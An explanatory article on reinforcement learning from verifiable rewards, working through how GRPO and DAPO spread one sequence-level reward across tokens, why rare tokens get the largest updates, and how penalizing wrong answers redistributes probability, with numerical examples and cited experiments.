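# How One Reward per Response Changes Token Probabilities in Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards

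## How a single reward reaches every token

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes a complete response to a problem, an automatic checker compares the final answer with the known solution, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the correct ones more probable and responses like the wrong ones less probable. RLVR suits any task where a program can check the result, but it has mostly been used for mathematics and code. It became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and developers now use it routinely for models that reason at length before answering.

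A response is a string of tokens, the units of text that a language model predicts, each a word or part of a word. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a typical response length of about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. The checker returns one number for the whole response, with no information about which tokens helped solve the problem. The usual training algorithms apply that number to every token, without credit assignment, which means working out which tokens deserve credit or blame for the outcome. Training still works, and it changes the model's predictions sharply at a few places in a text while leaving them almost unchanged at most others.

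### From logits to a sampled token

At each position in a response (a place in the text, together with everything before it) the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position. Because the draws are random, one prompt yields many different responses. RLVR depends on that variety because it learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones.

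Some positions leave more room for chance than others. The standard measure is entropy, which Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, write for a language model as

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v .$$

If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.056, and sampling nearly always produces the same token.

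### The verifier

The checker, or verifier, is usually a short program. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the verifier gives +1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 otherwise. To keep parsing simple, the developers rewrote their problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, a problem whose solution has the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ asks for $a+b+c$ instead.

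Small choices in the verifier's design can change what the model learns. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a verifier that read the answer from a box, the usual way to mark a final result, or took the last number in the text if there was no box. Their models gradually stopped boxing answers during training. A verifier that accepted only boxed answers removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

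### Advantages and the two objectives

A raw score of 1 or 0 says little without a comparison, because a correct answer to an easy problem is no achievement. Older algorithms trained a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model would do. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response $i$ is

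$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct response then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The advantages always sum to zero, and here two times 1.73 balances six times 0.58, up to rounding. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the normalization removes the offset and scale. If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

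GRPO then maximizes the following quantity, averaged over prompts and sampled groups:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

$T_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens. The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model divided by its probability when the response was sampled. It starts at 1 and moves away from that value as updates change the model. The advantage $A_i$ has no index $t$ because every token in response $i$ shares the same advantage.

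Because of the minimum and the clip, the objective stops rising once $\rho_{i,t}$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ for a token with positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for a token with negative advantage. Past that point the token contributes no gradient. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes divergence from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question.

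DAPO, the algorithm that gave its paper its name, keeps the advantages and changes much of the rest:

$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)$$

DAPO averages over all tokens in the group at once, so a token in a 1,000-token response weighs the same as one in a 10,000-token response. Under GRPO, the token in the shorter response weighs ten times as much. DAPO also drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because it argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. Its clipping limits are 0.2 below and 0.28 above. With the usual upper limit of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 is clipped at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 would be clipped only at 1.08, which a probability can't reach.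 The upper limit therefore affects only the unlikely token, and raising it to 0.28 gives that token slightly more room. DAPO also replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong with newly sampled ones, and it subtracts a penalty from the reward of very long responses, so the reward doesn't depend only on correctness.

### One multiplier for the whole response

It looks crude to hand every token the same number. The mathematics is kinder to it than intuition is.

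The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Its log-probability is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Suppose the aim is simply to raise the expected reward, treating the response as one indivisible choice. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over sampled responses, of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Substituting the sum gives

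$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\, g_t\Big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The vector $g_t$ is the token gradient, the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the token at position $t$. The same reward, $R(y)$, multiplies every token gradient. This is exact, so an algorithm that rewards whole sequences computes the same gradient as one that assigns the full sequence reward to each token.

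Replacing the reward by its difference from a baseline does no harm either. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the short proof: at any position, a constant multiplier $b$ contributes on average $b\sum_v p_v\nabla\log p_v = b\,\nabla\sum_v p_v$, and the probabilities always sum to 1, so this is zero. What the baseline does reduce is noise. (The group mean in GRPO includes the response's own reward, which shrinks the average gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ without turning it.)

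Mishra and colleagues also prove that GRPO gives every token in a response identical credit, which they call a credit assignment failure. That is a fair description of any single response, since a useless detour in a correct solution is reinforced along with the rest. But it is misleading about the average, because the average gradient is correct, at least for the plain policy gradient. GRPO departs from that gradient by dividing by response length and clipping individual tokens.

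### The expected push on a logit

Two success rates help explain how a uniform multiplier can produce the right average at each position. At a given position, let $Q_v$ be the success rate of responses that choose token $v$ there and then continue by ordinary sampling. Let $V=\sum_v p_v Q_v$ be the average of these success rates, weighted by the probability $p_v$ of choosing each token. GRPO never computes $Q_v$ or $V$ at that position, but the model and the problem determine both.

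For softmax probabilities, the derivative of $\log p_u$ with respect to the logit $z_v$ is $1-p_v$ if $u$ and $v$ are the same token and $-p_v$ if they differ. So when a response contains token $u$ and has advantage $A$, the update pushes the logit of $v$ by

$$\eta A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=u]-p_v\big),$$

a formula that *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) states with $\eta$ as the step size. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, with a larger rise when the sampled token was improbable. The pushes on all logits sum to zero, as *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out, so what a sample does is redistribute probability among the candidates.

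Now average over samples that reach the position. A response that picks $u$ there will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, depending on everything that comes later, but its average reward is $Q_u$ by definition. With a baseline $b$, and leaving out the step size, the average push on $v$ is

$$\sum_u p_u\,(Q_u-b)\big(\mathbf{1}[u=v]-p_v\big) = p_v(Q_v-b)-p_v(V-b) = p_v\,(Q_v-V).$$

On average, the baseline and the influence of the other tokens in the response cancel, leaving the token's advantage at this position, weighted by the probability that the model chooses it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses this classical result with an additional factor for how often sampling reaches the position, *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves it in a few lines, and Lin and colleagues restate it in the notation of RLVR. Dividing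 by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, scales the updates differently for each prompt, but with right-or-wrong rewards it does not change their sign on average.

For example, a model might start a problem with approach A with probability 0.6 or approach B with probability 0.4, then succeed 50% of the time with A and 10% of the time with B. Its average success rate is $V = 0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.1 = 0.34$. The expected update to A's logit is $0.6\times(0.5-0.34)=+0.096$, and the expected update to B's is $0.4\times(0.1-0.34)=-0.096$. With a step size of 1, the probability of A would rise from 0.6 to about 0.645, even though the algorithm isn't told that this position is the decisive one.

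If the model is instead choosing between two synonyms, again with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the success rate is 0.34 either way, both expected pushes are zero.

### The noise in any one batch

Although the push is zero on average, each sampled token is still pushed up if its response was correct and down if it was wrong. If the position comes first in the response, 0.34 is also the success rate for the whole prompt. With that rate subtracted from the reward as the baseline, there are four possible outcomes.

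| Sampled token and outcome | Push on A's logit | Chance at the fork | Chance at the synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | +0.264 | 0.30 | 0.204 |
| A, wrong | −0.136 | 0.30 | 0.396 |
| B, correct | −0.396 | 0.04 | 0.136 |
| B, wrong | +0.204 | 0.36 | 0.264 |
| Average push | | +0.096 | 0 |

Individual pushes take the same values at both positions but occur with different frequencies. At the fork, about a third of samples push the wrong way, and the standard deviation of a single push is 0.196, twice the average push. At the synonyms, where the choice does not matter, the standard deviation is slightly larger, at 0.232. Averaging over $n$ independent samples divides this noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so eight samples would reduce the fork's noise to 0.069, still about 70% of the average push.

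The problem is worse for real responses, because two long responses to the same prompt soon diverge, and from then on the text before each token is different. The exact text leading up to a token 5,000 tokens into a response usually occurs in only one sampled response.

*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines the forking value of a position as the variance of $Q_v$ over the model's next-token choices. It proves that the expected forking values along a response add up to the variance of the reward, $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the success rate of the whole prompt. This total can never exceed 0.25. For the fork above, the forking value is $0.6\times0.16^2+0.4\times0.24^2=0.038$, against a total of $0.34\times0.66=0.224$, so a single choice accounts for 17% of the variation in outcome. Because the total is limited, a response of thousands of tokens cannot contain many such forks. A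 prompt with a 25% success rate and responses of 10,000 tokens has an average forking value of about 0.00002 per token. The theorem does not determine how the total is divided among tokens. In measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, Zhao and colleagues found that most tokens have a negligible share, though the shared multiplier still applies to them.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of the noise by comparing plain GRPO with a method that assigns finer credit. They cut each response at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut to estimate the success rate there, and gave each segment additional credit equal to the change in that estimate from its start to its end. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an update with this finer credit was 1.56 times as efficient as a plain GRPO update, by a measure that counts both direction and noise. After the same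 number of updates, the model trained with finer credit was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, so on the same token budget GRPO made 584 updates while the finer-credit method made 50, and GRPO finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, GRPO was 7.8 points ahead.

The noise is real, and drawing more samples reduces it with little compute. This may not hold for the longest responses. The responses tested were at most 380 tokens long, and in runs that allowed 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

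### From the parameter step to a token's probability

The calculation of the expected push assumes that training can change each logit independently. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by giving every token in every context its own independent logit, but acknowledges that a real model's logits come from entangled internal parameters. An update changes these parameters, which the model uses at every position in every text.

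For small steps there is a simple rule connecting the two. If training changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, then the log-probability of token $j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log p_j \approx g_j\cdot\Delta\theta,$$

the inner product of its token gradient with the step. The inner product is positive if the step points partly along the token gradient, negative if it points partly against it, and zero if the two are perpendicular. Nothing in the rule requires token $j$ to have been in the batch. It applies equally to a token in a text that the model has never seen.

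Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, substitute the GRPO step itself, writing it as a sum over the $N$ tokens of the batch:

$$\Delta\log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2+\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,g_j\cdot g_k\Big)$$

The first term is the token's own contribution, which always has the same sign as its advantage. The sum is the combined effect of all the other tokens. For example, suppose a token in one of the two correct responses of the earlier group has advantage +1.73 and a gradient of length 1. If four tokens in the wrong responses, each with advantage −0.58, have gradients whose inner product with it is 0.8, their total effect is $-4\times0.8\times0.58\approx-1.86$. This slightly outweighs the token's own +1.73, so its probability falls even though its response was correct.

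Cheng and colleagues compared each token's log-probability before and after single GRPO steps and found that, for nearly half the tokens, it had moved in the direction opposite to the token's advantage.

### Why the reward does not fix the result

Shared parameters are therefore one reason that knowing all the rewards, or even all the values of $Q_v$, would not be enough to predict the trained model. Two models with identical probabilities but different internal representations would have different inner products between their token gradients, so the same batch would change them differently. The optimizer is another reason. Most training runs use Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so the actual step is no longer the plain weighted sum in the formula. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*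 (2025) compared measured changes in entropy during training with the predictions of a logit-level theory and found generally weak correlations. The paper's hypothesis is that the correlations are weak because the theory assumes plain gradient steps.

Finite sampling also affects how token probabilities change. The expected update depends on averages over all possible responses, but a training step uses only eight or sixteen responses per prompt. If a token appears in none of them, its probability changes only as a side effect of changes to other tokens' probabilities.

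Clipping and repeated updates enter together. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update for each batch of samples, in which case every importance ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never acts. The *DAPO* system samples 16 responses for each of 512 prompts and then makes 16 successive updates from them. From the second update onwards the model being trained is no longer the one that wrote the responses. According to *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, an unclipped token's gradient has weight $\rho_{i,t}A_i$, so tokens in the same response begin to carry different weights, and the clipped ones carry none. (A clipped token's probability can still go on rising, since updates from other tokens move it as well.)

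Each batch also depends on the ones before it. At the fork, the expected push on A equals $p_A\,p_B\,(Q_A-Q_B)$, which falls from 0.096 to 0.019 as A's probability rises to 0.95. The success rates change too, because they describe what the current model does after each choice. If training later made B the better approach, few samples would use B, so there would be little evidence of the change. At the synonyms, the expected push is zero at any probabilities, so if an early batch happens to move the model from 0.6 to 0.65, the reward does not, on average, push it back. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model would pull the probability back, but DAPO has no such penalty.

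## Why rare tokens receive the largest updates

Chance movements like these are largest when the model samples a token to which it gave a low probability. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tokens dominate GRPO's updates and hinder learning on tokens that the model already predicted with confidence.

A token is "rare" here if the model gave it little probability at a particular position, so even an ordinary word can be rare. Some kinds of token do tend to get lower probabilities than others. In *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2025) ranked frequently used tokens by the average probability the model gave them. Operators, brackets and variable names ranked highest, and general words such as "output", "particular" and "location"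 ranked lowest.

### The push from one sampled token

Leaving out the step size, a sampled token $u$ with advantage $A$ pushes its own logit by $A(1-p_u)$ and every other logit $z_v$ by $-Ap_v$. To measure the size of the whole push, add up the absolute values. The sampled token accounts for $|A|(1-p_u)$. Each other token accounts for $|A|p_v$, and since the other probabilities sum to $1-p_u$, together they account for $|A|(1-p_u)$ again:

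$$\text{size} = 2|A|(1-p_u)$$

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same expression for a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities. In this case, a difference in log-probability replaces the advantage.

Suppose the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the advantage is 1.

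| Probability of sampled token | Push on the three logits | Size | Size × frequency | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.10, −0.08, −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 8% |
| 0.08 | −0.90, +0.92, −0.02 | 1.84 | 0.147 | 72% |
| 0.02 | −0.90, −0.08, +0.98 | 1.96 | 0.039 | 19% |

Sampling the rarest token produces a push almost ten times as large as sampling the most common one. The difference is even larger where the model is nearly certain. The pushes from a thousand sampled tokens, each with probability 0.999, have a combined size of 2, about the same as the push from one token in the bottom row.

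### What "dominate" can mean

Rare tokens receive the largest updates when they are sampled, but they are sampled so seldom that the size of these updates overstates their share of the training signal. In the example, when each token's update is weighted by how often the token is sampled, the most common token contributes the most, 0.180 out of a total of 0.366.

In a real batch, some advantages are positive and others negative, so the pushes partly cancel. When many pushes with random signs are added, the squared Euclidean length of their sum is, on average, the sum of their squared lengths, so large pushes count for much more than small ones. The last column of the table weights each squared length by frequency. The two less likely tokens, which sampling picks one time in ten, supply 92% of the total. Rare tokens can therefore dominate the noise in an update even when they don't dominate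 the sum of the pushes' lengths.

The expected update does not favor rare tokens. The average push on a token's logit is $p_v(Q_v-V)$, which is small for a rare token unless its success rate is very different from the average. A rare token that leads to correct answers receives a large push the few times it is sampled, and its logit moves only slightly the rest of the time.

None of these measures shows whether rare tokens determine how other tokens' probabilities change. That depends on how the updates combine inside the network, so answering the question requires an experiment.

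### From logits to the layers below

Training changes the logits only by changing the model's parameters. Training software computes these changes by backpropagation, which starts with the gradient at the logits and works back one layer at a time, multiplying by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions.

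Yang and colleagues assume that the singular values of every layer $j$ lie between two positive constants, $c_j$ and $d_j$. They then bound the gradient $\delta_\ell$ that a single token sends to the activations of layer $\ell$, meaning the values that this layer passes on to the next:

$$\Big(\prod_{j>\ell}c_j\Big)|w|\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\,(1-p)\ \le\ \lVert\delta_\ell\rVert\ \le\ \Big(\prod_{j>\ell}d_j\Big)|w|\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

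$N$ is the size of the vocabulary. The weight $w$ combines the advantage, the importance ratio, clipping and the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and is usually close to the advantage. At the logits, where there are no further layers, the bound is tight, and the gradient's length is between 1 and 1.41 times $|w|(1-p)$. Le and colleagues give a similar bound for the gradient with respect to the parameters, also proportional to $1-p$.

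The assumption that Yang and colleagues call "not restrictive" provides weaker support than it seems to, because its constants multiply across layers. Even if every layer's singular values lay between 0.9 and 1.1, which would be remarkably uniform, the upper and lower bounds would differ by a factor of about 390 after 28 layers. A token at probability 0.9 and one near zero differ only tenfold in $1-p$, so the bounds would not be tight enough to determine which has the larger gradient.

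The assumption is also not enough to prove the lower bound. Backpropagation through the output layer compresses a gradient over more than 100,000 logits into one over a few thousand hidden values, so some nonzero logit gradients become zero whatever the singular values are. The upper bound doesn't have this problem. It guarantees that a token's gradient vanishes as its probability approaches 1, which is the part of the claim that matters most for near-certain tokens.

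Yang and colleagues measured the gradient with respect to all the model's parameters for tokens in different probability ranges. Its length was roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability.

### One update with different tokens switched off

The measurement came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, during GRPO training on knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each of three to seven islanders either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to use their statements to work out which ones are lying. The checker gives 2 points for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a partly correct one and −2 for a wrong one, and adds or subtracts a point for the format. A response has a positive advantage if it scores above its group's average, so a partly correct answer can have one when no answer in the group is fully correct.

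Yang and colleagues sorted the sampled tokens into four groups by probability, from below 0.25 to above 0.75. They made one update with all the tokens, one with only the lowest group and one with only the highest, and compared token probabilities before and after each. Each update used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, and they averaged the results over ten randomly sampled batches.

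Updating only the rare tokens changed probabilities in nearly the same pattern as updating all tokens, while updating only the common tokens produced a clearly different pattern. More surprisingly, updating only the rare tokens changed the common tokens' probabilities more than updating only the common tokens did.

A positive advantage is expected to raise a token's probability. The researchers also measured the share of tokens with a positive advantage whose probability did rise after a single update. This share was lower for tokens that started with a higher probability, and it was slightly under half for those above 0.75.

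Chance alone would give half, so the sign of the advantage was almost useless for predicting whether a common token's probability would rise or fall in a single step. A small shortfall below half over ten batches is weak evidence that GRPO systematically lowers the probability of common tokens in good responses. Counting directions also treats a negligible fall like a large one, and many of these tokens have almost no room to rise. A token with probability 0.999 can rise by at most 0.001.

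### Why common tokens move with the rare ones

Both findings follow from the first-order rule, under which a token's movement is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the parameter step. That step contains the gradients of every token in the batch, so a token's movement depends on the other tokens as well as itself. A common token has little effect on its own movement because that effect scales with the square of its gradient's length, and its gradient is small.

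The three-token example shows how easily something else can outweigh it. Suppose two correct responses reach the same position, and both have an advantage of 1. One continues with the token at 0.90 and the other with the token at 0.02. Multiplying the first row of pushes in the table by itself, logit by logit, and adding up gives the common token's effect on its own log-probability:

$$0.10^2+0.08^2+0.02^2=+0.017$$

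Multiplying the first row by the last gives the rare token's effect on it:

$$0.10\times(-0.90)+(-0.08)\times(-0.08)+(-0.02)\times0.98=-0.103$$

The common token loses probability, even though both responses were correct. It would take seven correct responses with the common token to outweigh one with the rarest. The effects would cancel exactly over a very large number of samples with equal advantages, but a group of eight responses is far too small for that.

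Tokens in different texts can also interact, because they share parameters. Cheng and colleagues derived this interaction for the output layer's weights. When the same token appears in two places, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, the interaction is roughly $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$ times the similarity of the model's internal representations at the two places. Different tokens usually interact much less.

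Suppose a correct response contains a closing bracket with probability 0.9. If the representations are alike, another bracket in the batch affects it with a strength of about $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ if that other bracket also has probability 0.9, and about $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ if it has probability 0.1. If the improbable bracket is in a wrong response, it pulls the common bracket's probability down several times harder than the common bracket's own gradient pushes it up. Common brackets would have to outnumber improbable ones nine to one, and all push in the same direction, to have the same effect. An update that excludes the common tokens can therefore change their probabilities more than an update computed only from them.

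Cheng and colleagues tested the idea by leaving chosen tokens out of an update. When they removed low-confidence occurrences of the token under study, that token ended up less probable than after the full update in 75% of cases, compared with 50% when they removed random tokens. The formula covers only the output layer, so it only approximates the effect of updating the whole model. In a separate comparison, updating the output layer alone moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as updating all parameters.

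*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) proves a related result for whole responses: the change in a correct response's likelihood depends on the tokens of all the other responses in its group, both correct and incorrect. The effect is stronger between tokens with similar representations and similar prediction errors.

### Does it hold with Adam?

The experiment with selective updates used one model, one kind of puzzle and plain gradient descent. For their full training runs, Yang and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, as most developers do. The difference in optimizer matters especially for this experiment.

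Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. Cheng and colleagues show that the gradient's size has almost no effect on the first step, when nearly every parameter moves by the learning rate, up or down according to the gradient's sign. With a fresh Adam optimizer, an update on only the common tokens would therefore be about as large as an update on only the rare ones, despite the common tokens' smaller gradients, and the most striking comparison in the experiment might give a different result. Rare tokens could still matter a great deal in an update that uses all tokens, because Adam rescales the gradient only after the tokens' contributions have been added together, and large contributions determine more of the signs.

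Plain gradient descent is at least a realistic way to do RLVR. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained three models with both plain gradient descent and AdamW and found similar accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, the average over six benchmarks was 70.0% with plain gradient descent and 69.5% with AdamW. But plain gradient descent changed about 0.01% of the parameters, while AdamW changed about 9%. Such different updates can have quite different inner products with the same token gradient, so similar accuracy does not mean that the two optimizers changed individual token probabilities in similar ways.

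*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), which shares an author with the 2025 paper, supports the part of the result that concerns gradients before any optimizer acts on them. In Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, the gradient from tokens with probability below 0.2 was 409% as long as the full gradient, and the gradient from tokens with probability above 0.8 was 50% as long. The rare-token gradient could be longer than the full gradient because gradients from other tokens partly cancel it, or because each gradient is averaged over the tokens in its own group. In the second case, 409% would describe the strength of a typical rare token's gradient, and the group's share of the update would be much smaller.

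The same study found that the order reverses when the software makes many updates from one batch of responses, because clipping then removes so many rare tokens that the common ones have the larger gradients. Over these updates, the importance ratios drift away from 1, and those of rare tokens drift furthest. Raising a token's logit by 0.3, with the other logits fixed, takes a probability of 0.02 to 0.027, a ratio of 1.34, which is beyond even DAPO's looser limit. The same rise takes 0.90 to 0.924, a ratio of 1.03. The study's theory predicts that the variance of the ratio grows with the square of $1-p$, and a fit to 54,173 tokens gave an exponent of 1.90.

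Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch in their puzzle training, which is near the end of the range where rare tokens receive the largest updates. The later study argues that this is why training has improved both with their remedy of giving rare tokens less weight and with the opposite approach of favoring uncertain tokens.

The best evidence on how token probabilities change in ordinary training comes from Cheng and colleagues, who measured them before and after single GRPO steps in three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. These measurements appear to come from training with Adam, since the team switched to plain gradient descent only for the experiments that removed chosen tokens. They ignored changes in log-probability smaller than one millionth, which partly addresses the problem of counting tiny changes. They also included responses with negative advantages, which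 Yang and colleagues' count left out. The proportions of tokens whose probabilities rose and fell were very similar in responses with positive and negative advantages, and so were the sizes of the changes.

That evidence supports the broader finding, across several models and probably with the usual optimizer, that a positive advantage does not always raise a token's probability. None of these studies repeated the selective updates with Adam, so they do not test whether rare tokens are the cause. When Cheng and colleagues masked responses that had negative advantages and trained only on the rest, far fewer tokens moved against their advantage. Much of the effect that pushes tokens in correct responses against their advantage must therefore come from training on incorrect responses.

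## What penalizing wrong answers does to right ones

When training penalizes a token in a wrong answer, it moves probability from that token to some of the others at the same position. Which ones gain depends on how probable the penalized token was to begin with.

### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the response is wrong. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, the sampled token's logit falls by 1 minus its probability, and every other token's logit rises by that token's own probability.

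| Penalized token | Change in the logits of A, B, C | New probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |
| B | +0.6, −0.7, +0.1 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.08 |
| C | +0.6, +0.3, −0.9 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 |

A penalty on A raises the probabilities of both B and C. B gains more than it would if A's loss were divided in proportion to the old probabilities, which would leave B at 0.42 and C at 0.14. A penalty on C raises B's logit by 0.3, but B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.26 because A's logit rises by twice as much.

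For small steps, a token gains probability only if its logit change is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. When the penalty falls on C, that average is $0.6\times0.6+0.3\times0.3-0.1\times0.9=0.36$, which is more than B's 0.3. In general, a penalty on token $u$ raises the probability of another token $v$ only if

$$p_u+p_v>\sum_w p_w^2 .$$

The right-hand side is 0.46 in this example. A's probability alone exceeds that, so penalizing A raises the probability of every other token, whereas penalizing C raises only A's.

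Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this the squeezing effect. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, often written in advance by people or by another model. Long DPO runs made even the preferred responses less probable, and every response that Ren and Sutherland tracked lost probability during DPO. Their explanation is that the penalties squeezed the lost probability into whatever the model already favored, which could differ from both responses in the pair.

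For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that the penalized output always loses probability and the most probable of the others always gains. The outputs in between tend to lose, especially when the distribution is already peaked and the penalized output is improbable. For example, if the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, penalizing the least probable output raises the most probable one to 0.96 and lowers the middle one to 0.04.

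Squeezing should be milder in RLVR, because the model writes the wrong answers itself, so they consist mostly of tokens to which it gave high probability. If A, B and C all fail equally often, weighting each row of the table by how often the model samples that token gives average probabilities of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10, close to where they started. But a small batch may contain the rare token, and the penalty on that token is then close to the maximum.

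### Training on right or wrong answers alone

To separate the effects of rewards and penalties, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on either correct responses only or incorrect responses only. Right-only training gave each correct response a reward of +1, and wrong-only training gave each incorrect response a reward of −1. The team did not subtract the mean reward, because doing so would have reduced every reward to zero.

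The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. Its metric was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve given many attempts. AIME and AMC are American high-school mathematics contests.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
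|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Wrong, plus right at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Wrong-only training came within about two points of the other methods at pass@1, although it never rewarded a correct answer. It also kept the base model's breadth, which right-only training lost. On MATH, right-only training's pass@k was below the base model's from $k=4$ onward. The contest results at pass@256 are less informative because AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. Entropy on held-out problems also stayed close to the base model's under wrong-only training, but it fell quickly under right-only training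 and more slowly under GRPO.

The team also trained Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, where it answers without a long chain of thought. On MATH, wrong-only training reached 94.0% at pass@1 and GRPO reached 93.9%, while right-only training did not improve the score. The model already scored 94.5% in its thinking mode, so wrong-only training and GRPO may mostly have made an existing ability available in non-thinking mode.

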